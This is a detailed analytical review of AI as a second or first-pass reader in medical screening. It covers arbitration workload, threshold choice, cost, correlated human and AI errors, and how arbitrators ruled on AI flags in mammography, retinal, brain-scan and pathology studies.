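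Moving the threshold can correct a shift like this, although Kelly and colleagues expect that larger changes in imaging may require retraining. Checking the result is harder, because the whole live test included only 73 cancers and recall rates varied a lot from week to week. A service can control the number of flags within a few weeks, but finding out how many cancers the new threshold misses will take far longer.

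In Aberdeen, the AI's vendor recommended recalibrating it before the study began, but de Vries and colleagues couldn't do this because of time and governance constraints. They used thresholds from older data at the same site and paused changes to the X-ray machines. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the older data.

For the same reason, published results may not carry over to another service. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies test an AI at one site, on one vendor's machine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that AI vendors also update their software regularly. An old threshold may not suit a new version.

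### Two thresholds on the same mammograms

The Danish simulation in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, where the AI replaced the first reader, also tested a higher threshold. The AI matched the average first reader's sensitivity (63.7%) at the lower threshold and specificity (97.8%) at the higher one.

| | Two humans | AI matched on sensitivity | AI matched on specificity |
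| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitration rate | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| PPV | 22.0% | 18.1% | 22.0% |

Among the 257,671 screens, the AI flagged about 100 more cancers and about 3,300 more women without cancer at the lower threshold than at the higher one. This led to 2,990 more arbitrations. After arbitration, screening at the lower threshold had found 33 more cancers, with about 90 extra arbitrations and 50 extra recalls for each.

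The difference in reading time is small. At k = 5, the AI saves 0.89 readings per case with the lower threshold and 0.95 with the higher one. The recalls matter more, because each one means further tests for a woman who usually turns out to be healthy. The researchers thought that only the higher threshold, with its stable recall rate, would relieve the pressure on staff. Like the Victorian simulation, theirs filled in missing verdicts at the accuracy of real arbitrators, which is probably too high.

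In Aberdeen, the last few cancers took even more work to find. With the lower threshold, 1,345 extra reviews led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses. According to de Vries and colleagues, a higher threshold would have required 896 reviews and led to 10 of the 11 diagnoses. The eleventh cancer therefore took another 449 reviews and 10 recalls, although a difference of one cancer could easily be chance.

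### When humans already agree

The number of disagreements an AI adds also depends on how often humans disagree without it. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had independently judged each photograph for three diseases. The researchers paired the AI with one specialist and used another's recorded answer to settle disagreements, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. They had set the AI's threshold on other data, aiming for 99% sensitivity. Two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

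| Disease | Two specialists disagree | Specialist and AI disagree | Sensitivity, humans only | Sensitivity, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macular degeneration | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% |

Specialists easily recognise vein occlusion, a blocked vein in the retina, and they almost never disagreed about it. The AI falsely flagged 492 of the 6,552 photographs without it, and these false flags account for nearly all of the 7.3%. The second specialist dismissed 490 to 492 of them, depending on the specialist. So the AI caused about 480 extra arbitrations and helped find between one and four more cases.

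Baek and colleagues count an arbitration as one reading, so vein occlusion still needed only 1.07 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 for two humans. If an arbitration counted as five readings, the AI would save about 32% of the work instead of 46%.

Lowering the threshold was more useful for macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, than for vein occlusion. When Baek and colleagues raised the target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5%, the whole procedure's sensitivity for macular degeneration rose from 85.4% to 94.0% with one pair of specialists, and its specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. For vein occlusion, the same change raised sensitivity by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

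The results also depended on which specialists were paired. One specialist flagged 17.4% of photographs for macular degeneration, another 12.5% and the third 7.8%. The two pairs that included the specialist who flagged the most photographs exceeded the humans-only sensitivity. The third pair didn't, because its members overruled more of the AI's correct flags. These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to the AI, since the same three specialists helped decide the correct answers.

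### Adding prices

An AI has to save money as well as time. If an AI reading costs a fraction f of a human reading, the saving per case falls to the cost of 1 − f − k(d₁ − d₀) human readings, and it reaches zero when the disagreement rate has risen by (1 − f)/k.

Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, put a radiologist's reading at £5.90 and an AI reading at £4.72, a price they had discussed with the vendor. Before any arbitration, reading a mammogram therefore costs £10.62 with a human and an AI, and £11.80 with two humans. Since f is 0.8, a rise of 4 points in the disagreement rate would cancel this saving at k = 5. The rise of nearly 4 points in arbitration at the five NHS services would use up almost all of the saving, and the rise of 9 points in Sharma and colleagues' simulation would turn it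 into a loss.

In the model by Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, which includes arbitration, treatment and quality of life, there was almost no difference between the two options. The AI saved £4.89 per woman over her lifetime with a tiny loss of health, and had a 54% chance of being better value. The highest price worth paying for the AI was £5.50 per scan. Raising its specificity to 99% increased that price to £8.85, while raising its sensitivity by about five percentage points hardly changed it. One reason may be that arbitrators in the model catch every cancer sent to them. An AI a few percentage points worse than human readers on both measures wasn't worth using even if it was free.

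Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, reached a more favourable result using very different prices. They priced a human reading at £25.11, which already includes some arbitration, and the AI at £5.91 per screen, including licence and running costs. At those prices and k = 5, the disagreement rate could rise by roughly 15 percentage points before the cost of extra arbitration cancelled the saving. Replacing one reader with AI saved £31 per woman invited and slightly improved health. The accuracy figures came from a Swedish trial, but the licence fee was for a different product from the one tested there. Using the AI alone, with no disagreements to settle, saved £160, but the margin of error for the health effect included both a loss and a gain.

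An analysis that leaves arbitration out of the reading cost can make a small saving look secure. *Cost-effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms* (Wild, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost per screen of £9.66 for two humans and £9.55 for a human and an AI, but these figures cover only the two readings. At k = 5, one extra arbitration in every 200 cases would wipe out the 11p difference. Because that difference is so small, most of the £8.19 that the paper estimates the AI saves per woman must come from the AI's assumed accuracy.

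Fees can also affect the savings. In Western Australia, replacing one reader with an AI would have cut radiologists' readings by 41% but the cost of reading by only a third, because the programme pays more for an arbitration than for an initial reading.

### Choosing a threshold for the whole procedure

In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, researchers almost always used the vendor's default threshold or a cutoff fixed in advance on other data. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents them from picking whichever one makes the results look best. But a threshold that works well for the AI alone may not work well when the AI is combined with a reader and an arbitrator.

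In the Danish figures, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one lowered the AI's own sensitivity by 5.1 percentage points. It lowered the sensitivity of the whole procedure by only 1.6 points, because human readers had caught many of the cancers that the AI missed at the higher threshold.

Suppose the arbitrator in the 10,000-person example performs like the Norwegian meetings, recalling 67% of the disputed people who are sick and 23% of those who are healthy.

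| AI specificity | AI alone: cases found / false alarms | Whole procedure: cases found / false alarms | Arbitrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 74 / 297 | 83 / 193 | 798 |
| 95% | 81 / 495 | 86 / 244 | 972 |
| 93% | 85 / 693 | 87 / 296 | 1,148 |
| 90% | 89 / 990 | 89 / 373 | 1,413 |
| 80% | 95 / 1,980 | 92 / 630 | 2,300 |

Lowering the AI's specificity from 93% to 90% adds 73 false alarms for each extra case the AI finds on its own. After arbitration, the figure is only about 48, because the arbitrator dismisses most of the new false alarms. A service willing to accept 60 false alarms per extra case would therefore reject the lower threshold if it looked at the AI alone, but accept it if it looked at the results after arbitration. However, each extra case found also requires about 165 arbitrations, or more than 800 readings at k = 5.

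The example assumes that arbitrators recall the same share of disputed cases at every threshold. They might well dismiss a larger share of the AI's flags when it flags more people, in which case a lower threshold would find fewer extra cancers than the table suggests.

It also assumes independent errors, which can mislead a service that works out a threshold from the AI's accuracy alone. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) tested an AI that clears low-scoring mammograms by itself and leaves the rest to a radiologist, which amounts to believe-the-negative. At a threshold where the AI alone caught 72.3% of cancers, the AI and the radiologist together caught 62.2%. Going by the study's other figures, the radiologists alone caught between 76.5% and 78.5%, so independent errors would have given a combined rate of only 55% to 57%. A service that assumed independence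 would have overestimated how many cancers it would miss, and might have set the threshold too low, sending its radiologists more mammograms than necessary.

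## What a disagreement says about the case and about who is wrong

Every disagreement takes time to settle, but it is also evidence that the human or the AI has made a mistake. How strongly it suggests that the human is wrong depends on how accurate each usually is.

Suppose a human is right on 80% of yes/no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
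| Human right | 72% | 8% |
| Human wrong | 18% | 2% |

The human is wrong on 20% of the questions overall, but comparing their answer with the AI's gives a better estimate of how likely they are to be wrong on a given question. The two disagree on 26% of the questions, and the human is wrong in 69% of those disagreements (18 out of 26). They agree on the other 74%, and are both wrong in only 2.7% of those.

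When the human and the AI disagree, the odds that the human is wrong equal the AI's odds of being right divided by the human's. Here that is 9 divided by 4, or 2.25 to 1. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the same human would be wrong in 92% of disagreements. A human who is right 95% of the time would be wrong in only 32% of disagreements with the original AI. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree.

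### How shared mistakes change the odds

Suppose the human's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.41, as researchers found on a set of AI safety tasks. The two then disagree on only 16% of questions, and the human is wrong in 81% of those disagreements because the AI makes few mistakes that the human doesn't also make. But when they agree, they are wrong 8% of the time, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Disagreements also expose only 65% of the human's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

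This kind of overlap occurs in reading brain scans. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The first radiologist, usually a trainee on call, missed 24 of 176 brain bleeds, and the best product, made by Aidoc, missed 17. They missed seven of the same bleeds, compared with the two or three expected if their errors were independent. Another product missed 64 bleeds, including 21 of the radiologist's 24, compared with about nine expected by chance. The true overlap may be larger, since nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had cleared.

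Some shared misses are probably unavoidable. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers, and the AI had given 19 of them a low score. Even knowing the diagnosis, radiologists saw no sign of cancer on 12 of those 19 earlier mammograms.

### Why rare conditions are different

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 1% of them sick, the human is wrong in 42% of the disagreements, as the odds rule predicts from the overall accuracies. But this average describes hardly any individual dispute. When only one of them flags a person, the flag is right only about 2.5% of the time, whoever raised it. So the human is wrong in about 2.5% of the disputes where only the AI flags someone and about 97.5% of those where only the human does. When they agree, they are almost always right if both clear a person but wrong about a third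 of the time if both flag one. A service that used the 69% and 3% figures from the first example would make bad decisions about nearly everyone.

The value of a lone flag also varies greatly between products. In the Stockholm scans, when Aidoc's software flagged a scan that the first radiologist had cleared, there was a 30% to 49% chance of a bleed. For the product that shared 21 of the radiologist's misses, the chance was 3% to 4%. (These are ranges because some of the AI's false alarms may have been on scans that the radiologist also flagged.)

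### Checking finished reports

Hospitals can also use disagreements to look for mistakes in finished reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program analysed the images, another extracted findings from the written reports, and the system listed the mismatches. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed all 5,289 mismatches and identified 47 relevant misses, of which the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Most were lung nodules.

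That is one confirmed miss for every 151 reviews. But the vendor's radiologist spent only about three seconds on each case, so the first review took less than five hours and led to at least seven confirmed misses per hour. Some mismatches came from the wording of the report. In a sample of the disputed reports, 18% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease". Topff and colleagues also cite a study by Hwang and colleagues that looked only at X-rays reported as normal, in which about one AI flag in seven was a relevant miss.

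Disagreements about head scans have been more productive. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared an earlier version of Aidoc's software with radiology reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. The two disagreed on 162 scans, and a blinded neuroradiologist found bleeding in 62 of these. The AI alone had caught 29 of the bleeds, and the report alone had caught the other 33. The study's error rates imply that the AI also raised about 90 false alarms and the reports about 10, so the AI was right in a little under a quarter of the disputes. When only the report mentioned a bleed, it was real about four times in five, compared with about one time in four when only the AI flagged one. Of the bleeds that the reports missed, 85% came outside regular working hours.

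Even when an AI's finding is confirmed, the human may not have made an error. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, the AI flagged 20 of 2,916 head scans whose reports mentioned no bleeding. Ten were false alarms and one was unclear. The other nine showed blood, but a separate report had already described it in two cases and it was a normal result of surgery in three, which left four possible misses.

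Pathologists have checked their reports in a similar way before signing them. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), pathologists at two English centres locked their reports on 386 patients before opening the AI's output. The protocol required adjudication for 142 cases, and pathologists chose to send another 16. These reviews changed 21 reports, five of them in ways that could have affected treatment. The second pathologist could see the first one's opinion, which may have reduced the number of changes.

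| Reports checked | Cases | Reviews | Reports found wrong or changed | Share of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 0.7% |
| Head scans, 18 hospitals | 4,946 | 162 | about 38 | 23% |
| Head scans, one trauma centre | 2,916 | 20 | up to 5 | up to 25% |
| Prostate biopsies | 386 | 158 | 21 | 13% |

The prostate biopsies also show that both parties to a disagreement can be wrong. Pathologists put each cancer in one of five grade groups according to how aggressive it looks, and 19 of the 21 changes were to that grade. In 10 of the 19, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first answer nor the AI's. In two of these, the AI drew attention to a real mistake but suggested a higher grade than the pathologist's, when the adjudicated grade was lower. Two AI systems that disagree can also both be wrong. When a person settled disputes between two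 language models in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, neither model's label was correct in about one dispute in ten.

Alerts on breast biopsies were also a mixture of useful and useless. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) reports on 5,954 cases at an Israeli laboratory, where software raised an alert if it detected signs of a more serious diagnosis than the pathologist's. Three quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis. The other quarter led pathologists to order more tissue sections or stains, which took far longer than three seconds. In one case, the pathologist had diagnosed a 30-year-old woman with a cancer confined to the milk ducts and, after the alert, found that it was invasive.

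None of these checks could find mistakes in the reports that the AI accepted.

### When the answer key is wrong

When experts and an AI disagree in medicine, the AI is usually wrong, but in physics the strongest models are now right in most disagreements, even when the experts prepared their answers in advance.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, but several of those 49 had first been marked wrong. When the researchers took the disputed answers back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of those cases.

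The odds rule makes this result unsurprising. If Astra is right 98% of the time and an expert's prepared solution is right 95% of the time, the expert is wrong in more than 70% of disagreements. A disagreement with GLM 5.3, which solved only 21 of the 50 problems, would usually mean that GLM was wrong.

Agreement is also stronger evidence here than on a yes/no question, because two people who make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same long number. It isn't proof, though, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems and could have made the same error as a model.

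A larger audit found the same pattern in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists looked only at the 250 questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong:

| What was at fault | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question or its official answer | 143 | 57% |
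| The marking of a correct answer | 95 | 38% |
| The model | 12 | 5% |

Some of the marking errors were trivial. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

The 5% figure probably understates how often the model is to blame in an ordinary dispute. Ansari and colleagues chose questions on which every attempt failed, so they left out those the model sometimes got right, where a wrong answer is more likely to be an occasional slip. A faulty question also doesn't always mean that the model was right. If the question omits an assumption, two different answers may both be reasonable.

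On the other two benchmarks, the physicists audited questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found faults in 51 of 106. If they had checked only the questions the model failed, any faulty questions it "passed" would have stayed in the test.

### Disputed cases as difficult or risky cases

A disagreement can be informative about a case even when nobody has clearly made an error. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that items on which people take opposing sides are harder for models to predict. In the Norwegian screening data, a radiologist's flag was still informative after a consensus meeting had rejected it. Martiniussen and colleagues found that women the meeting had dismissed, most of whom only one radiologist had flagged, had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a next-round cancer compared with women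 both radiologists had cleared.

AI flags can be similarly informative. In the Turkish data behind *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, the AI flagged 35 of 138 earlier mammograms (25%) from women later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 7% of mammograms from women without cancer. The researchers had chosen the threshold using some of the same women, so the gap may be somewhat smaller among other women.

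It is harder to say that the radiologists were wrong to clear such mammograms. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* looked at 120 interval cancers to which an AI had given its highest score. The AI had marked the right place in 93. When radiologists re-examined the images knowing the diagnosis, they saw nothing or only non-specific signs in 68 of those 93, and they classed just 13 as cancers that the original readers should have caught. This may help explain why arbitrators dismiss some AI flags that later turn out to be cancer.

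AI models can mark the site of a cancer years before it is diagnosed. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* studied cancers whose two previous mammograms had both received high AI scores. Four years before diagnosis, two AI models had marked the right place in 61% and 57% of cases, but radiologists rated 89% of these as normal or as showing only non-specific signs. Because the study started from women who developed cancer, it can't show how many women with the same scores never did.

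If radiologists can't see a cancer on an image, asking another one to read it won't help much, but a different test might. The ScreenTrustMRI trial (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*) invited women who had a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either have an MRI or not. This approach treats the disagreement as a measure of risk, so no one has to decide whether the radiologist misread the mammogram.

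### Choosing what to review

Disagreements are useful for choosing cases to review as long as errors are more likely in those cases than in others. The chest X-ray system was almost always wrong when it disagreed with a report, but it still narrowed 25,104 X-rays to a list that one person could check in an afternoon.

Disagreement between AI models can serve the same purpose before any human has answered. In *ReviewMap* (2026), a panel of models sorted 470 peer-review comments into types. The models disagreed on 69 comments, and the panel's label conflicted with the human label on 30 of these (43%), compared with 17 of the 401 unanimous comments (about 4%). Reviewing only the 69 comments, 15% of the total, would therefore have found 64% of the conflicts.

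*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreements between models to choose examples for experts who were revising a codebook, the instructions for labelling a set of texts. With a few hours of expert work, the best version of this method produced a codebook that outperformed one that took experts months. In that version, experts also gave their reasons, so the choice of examples may not account for all the gain.

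The largest disagreements aren't always the ones most worth a person's time. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. The researchers then added human judgments on only a few aspects and predicted each paper's average reviewer score.

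Their simplest rule values a human judgment on aspect j at

β_j² × Var(H_j⊥).

H_j⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, and Var is how much that part varies between papers. β_j measures how strongly it affects the final score. If an AI always rates clarity two points too high, it disagrees with humans on every paper, but Var is zero. Subtracting two points would correct the error without any human input. A human judgment that the AI can't predict is also worth little if it has no effect on the final score.

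With two human judgments per paper, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than this rule did. That difference is substantial, because replacing all the AI's scores with human ones lowered the error by only about 0.2 points for one of the models. Choosing aspects only by their effect on the final score often did worse than choosing at random.

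With three judgments per paper, the rule always picked the same three aspects (whether the evidence supported the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have worked just as well. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, which also supplied the scores they were predicting. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, two or three aspects still provided most of the benefit of all ten.

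Medical checks already account for relevance in simpler ways. The chest X-ray system ignored findings such as hardening of the aorta, which were unlikely to need action. The prostate protocol didn't require adjudication when the pathologist and the AI differed only on whether a cancer belonged in the highest or second-highest grade group, which happened in 18 cases.

A rule based on past data can also miss something rare but important. Fewer than 4% of the conference reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never referred ethics to a human. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects and fully review a random share of cases, including cases the rule would have left to the AI.

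## Reader studies of how arbitrators rule on AI flags

Reader studies record how real readers rule, which simulations have to assume. In the main study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, 22 NHS readers worked in pairs to settle 8,732 cases from two London screening centres.

### How the London study worked

The researchers ran Google's AI on the mammograms of 50,000 women, half from each centre. Most of the mammograms were from 2016. They left out 4,354 women whose images the AI couldn't process, such as those with breast implants, and 44 with incomplete or conflicting records. For the other 45,602, they compared the original first and second readers with a pairing of the original first reader and the AI.

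Whenever a centre's own rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers decided together whether to recall the woman. Pairs settled disputes between two human readers as well as disputes between a reader and the AI, so the same laboratory conditions applied to both. Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then at the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or boxes showing what the AI had marked. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers trained on the AI with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with known outcomes.

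In this study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations (93%) concerned women without cancer, so the arbitrators' task was close to their usual one, unlike in most reader studies. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram, which is long enough to include the next screening visit.

### Final accuracy

Replacing the second reader with the AI made little difference to the final results. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI versus 48.0% with two human readers, specificity was 96.8% versus 96.5%, and the recall rate was 3.9% versus 4.2%. The differences in sensitivity and recall could be due to chance.

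The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. That is a loose limit for specificity, since a five-point fall would more than double the recall rate, but specificity didn't fall.

The sensitivity of about 50% is low for a screening programme because 371 of the 723 cancers were found only after the original screening, 136 of them between visits and 235 at the next one. Most audits leave out next-round cancers, and many of these tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. Of the 352 cancers the centres found at the original screening, each arrangement caught between 92% and 93%.

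That figure would have been 100% for the two humans if the new arbitrators had agreed with the old ones, but they dismissed 26 cancers that the centres had recalled in real life. The new arbitrators could only match the old ones or do worse on this measure, because a cancer that the original arbitrators dismissed doesn't count as found at screening. Still, the result shows that arbitrators can reach different verdicts on the same case, whereas simulations that reuse old verdicts treat them as fixed.

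### The extra cancers that didn't survive arbitration

The AI's potential advantage was in the cancers that the original screening had missed. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The counts below follow from the study's percentages:

| Cancers | Two humans: flagged by either | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: recalled |
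| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found at original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The AI arrangement was 70 cancers ahead before arbitration and nine ahead afterwards.

Publicity about this AI has mostly used figures from before arbitration. *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, Google's announcement by Matias and Shetty, highlighted that the AI identified 25% of interval cancers. HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reported a rise from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. After arbitration in the London study, the rates were 7.6 with two humans and 7.8 with the AI.

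The London recall rates were lower than the comparable figures in both simulations. In the Western Australian simulation, arbitrators had to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers in newly disputed cases for the AI to be fairly certain to improve detection. In London, only 12 of the 44 flagged interval cancers (27%) ended in a recall. The Victorian simulation assumed that arbitrators catch 97.5% of the cancers they see, not counting next-round cancers. The nearest equivalent in London is 86%, which is inflated because it includes agreed flags that went straight to recall at one centre.

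### The 93 dismissed cancers

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged. They avoided about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed, a ratio many services would accept.

The average combines sharply different results, though. The AI flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screening and about 105 of the later ones, as calculated from the shares of women with at least one AI mark.

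| Women flagged by the AI | Number | AI overruled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer found at original screening | about 332 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 74% |

The arbitrators were very good at upholding the AI's flags on cancers that the original readers had also found. When the original readers had missed a cancer, the arbitrators dismissed the AI's flag about as often as they did for healthy women, so their verdicts were almost no help in telling which of these flags were right.

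In many cases, they had good reason to reject what the AI showed them. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

If the box surrounds healthy tissue, an arbitrator who sees nothing suspicious in it is right about the box, even though the woman has cancer. Further tests might still have found the tumour, but only by luck. If the arbitrators had upheld the AI in the 48 cases where it had marked a cancer correctly, sensitivity would have risen from 49% to about 56%. This is roughly the most that better arbitration could have gained from this AI, apart from the nine women with no recorded location. The 56% figure also assumes that further tests would have confirmed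 all of those cancers, some of them years before they were actually diagnosed.

### Why arbitrators dismissed correct marks

The researchers suggest that extra marks distracted the arbitrators. Women whose cancers were dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without. But a mark in the wrong place counts as a false mark, so the 36 cases in which the AI mislocated the cancer account for much of that 1.27. Distraction can explain at most the 20 or so cases in which the AI marked both the cancer and something else, since in the other 24 it marked only the cancer.

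Earlier mammograms are another possible explanation. The AI used only the current images, while the arbitrators could compare them with previous ones, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. Among the dismissed cancers, 75% had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. This difference isn't strong evidence, because 79% of women in the English data from Cooper and colleagues had been screened before, which is close to the rate among the dismissed cancers. The rate among arbitrated cases is unusually low, probably because readers and software flag more healthy women at a first visit. A better comparison would be with the correct AI flags that arbitrators upheld.

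The arbitrators' own answers don't settle the matter either. Where earlier images existed, the arbitrators said the images had changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers, slightly more than the 60% for all cases arbitrated with the AI.

Distrust of the AI may also explain why arbitrators dismissed its flags. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey at the end, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. One didn't trust it at all, and five trusted it more. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images existed. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI. However, people who have just overruled a flag are bound to be dissatisfied with it, so the 87% does little to explain why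 they overruled it.

Other evidence suggests that radiologists give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment with professional radiologists, whose performance didn't improve on average when they saw AI predictions. Consensus meetings in a Swedish screening trial also appear to have given AI flags less weight than radiologists' flags.

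The simplest explanation is that the arbitrators looked at the right spot and couldn't see a cancer there. Two radiologists had passed over most of these tumours, and the arbitrators had examined the images before they saw the AI's boxes. To separate this explanation from distrust of the AI, researchers would have to show arbitrators the same marks and tell some of them that the marks came from a colleague. The London study couldn't make this comparison because the readers always knew which marks came from the AI.

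### The extra arbitrations and the time saved

Arbitrations rose far more at centre 1 than at centre 2. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, and its two human readers had seldom disagreed. Centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader flagged, so it was already arbitrating 11.3% of all women's cases. Its readers also flagged cases more often, so removing one of them eliminated many flags and partly offset those the AI added.

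| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrations with two humans | 891 | 2,558 | 3,449 |
| Arbitrations with a human and the AI | 2,158 | 3,125 | 5,283 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% | 53% |
| Reading time saved, as reported | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| Reading time saved, counting all arbitrations | 33% | 34% | 34% |

The last two rows differ because of how the researchers calculated the saving. They counted each arbitration as five readings. The AI removed 45,602 readings and added 1,834 arbitrations, or 9,170 readings, for a net saving of 36,432. They divided this by the 91,204 screening readings that two humans would have done, which gives 40%. But two humans also generate 3,449 arbitrations, or 17,245 readings, and including these in the total lowers the saving to 34%.

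Women whose mammograms the AI can't process still need two human readers. Adding their 8,708 readings to both totals lowers the saving to 31%, close to the 32% in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covered five services. The number of readings saved is about 0.8 per woman whose mammograms the AI can process, regardless of how the percentage is calculated.

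Counting all arbitrations also makes the apparent difference between the centres almost disappear. Centre 2 had fewer extra arbitrations, but it started with a larger workload.

The extra arbitrations at centre 1 may have prevented some unnecessary recalls. The centre's recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, while centre 2's hardly changed. At centre 1, an agreed recall skips arbitration, and two humans probably agree on more false alarms than a human and an AI do. Replacing one human with the AI would then send more of the first reader's false alarms to arbitrators, who could dismiss them.

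### When the second reader checks an AI's work

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists in Strasbourg tested a different procedure, with no arbitrator, and varied what the readers knew. Either a radiologist or an AI read the mammograms first and marked anything suspicious. The second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the marks, could accept, reject or add to them, and made the final decision.

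The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four second readers each read all 220 sets. For each woman, the researchers randomly chose whether the second reader would see an AI's marks or a human's, and whether to reveal which. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance wouldn't reveal the source. The AI was a commercial product, and one of the researchers worked for its maker.

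As first reader, the AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity (83.6% against 84.3%) but had lower specificity (71.5% against 84.5%). Second readers raised specificity to 79.5%, but the final decision was still correct less often when the AI had read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

However, second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The difference was mostly due to false alarms.

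This may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, rather than because readers had a healthy scepticism towards machines. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The analysis accounted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

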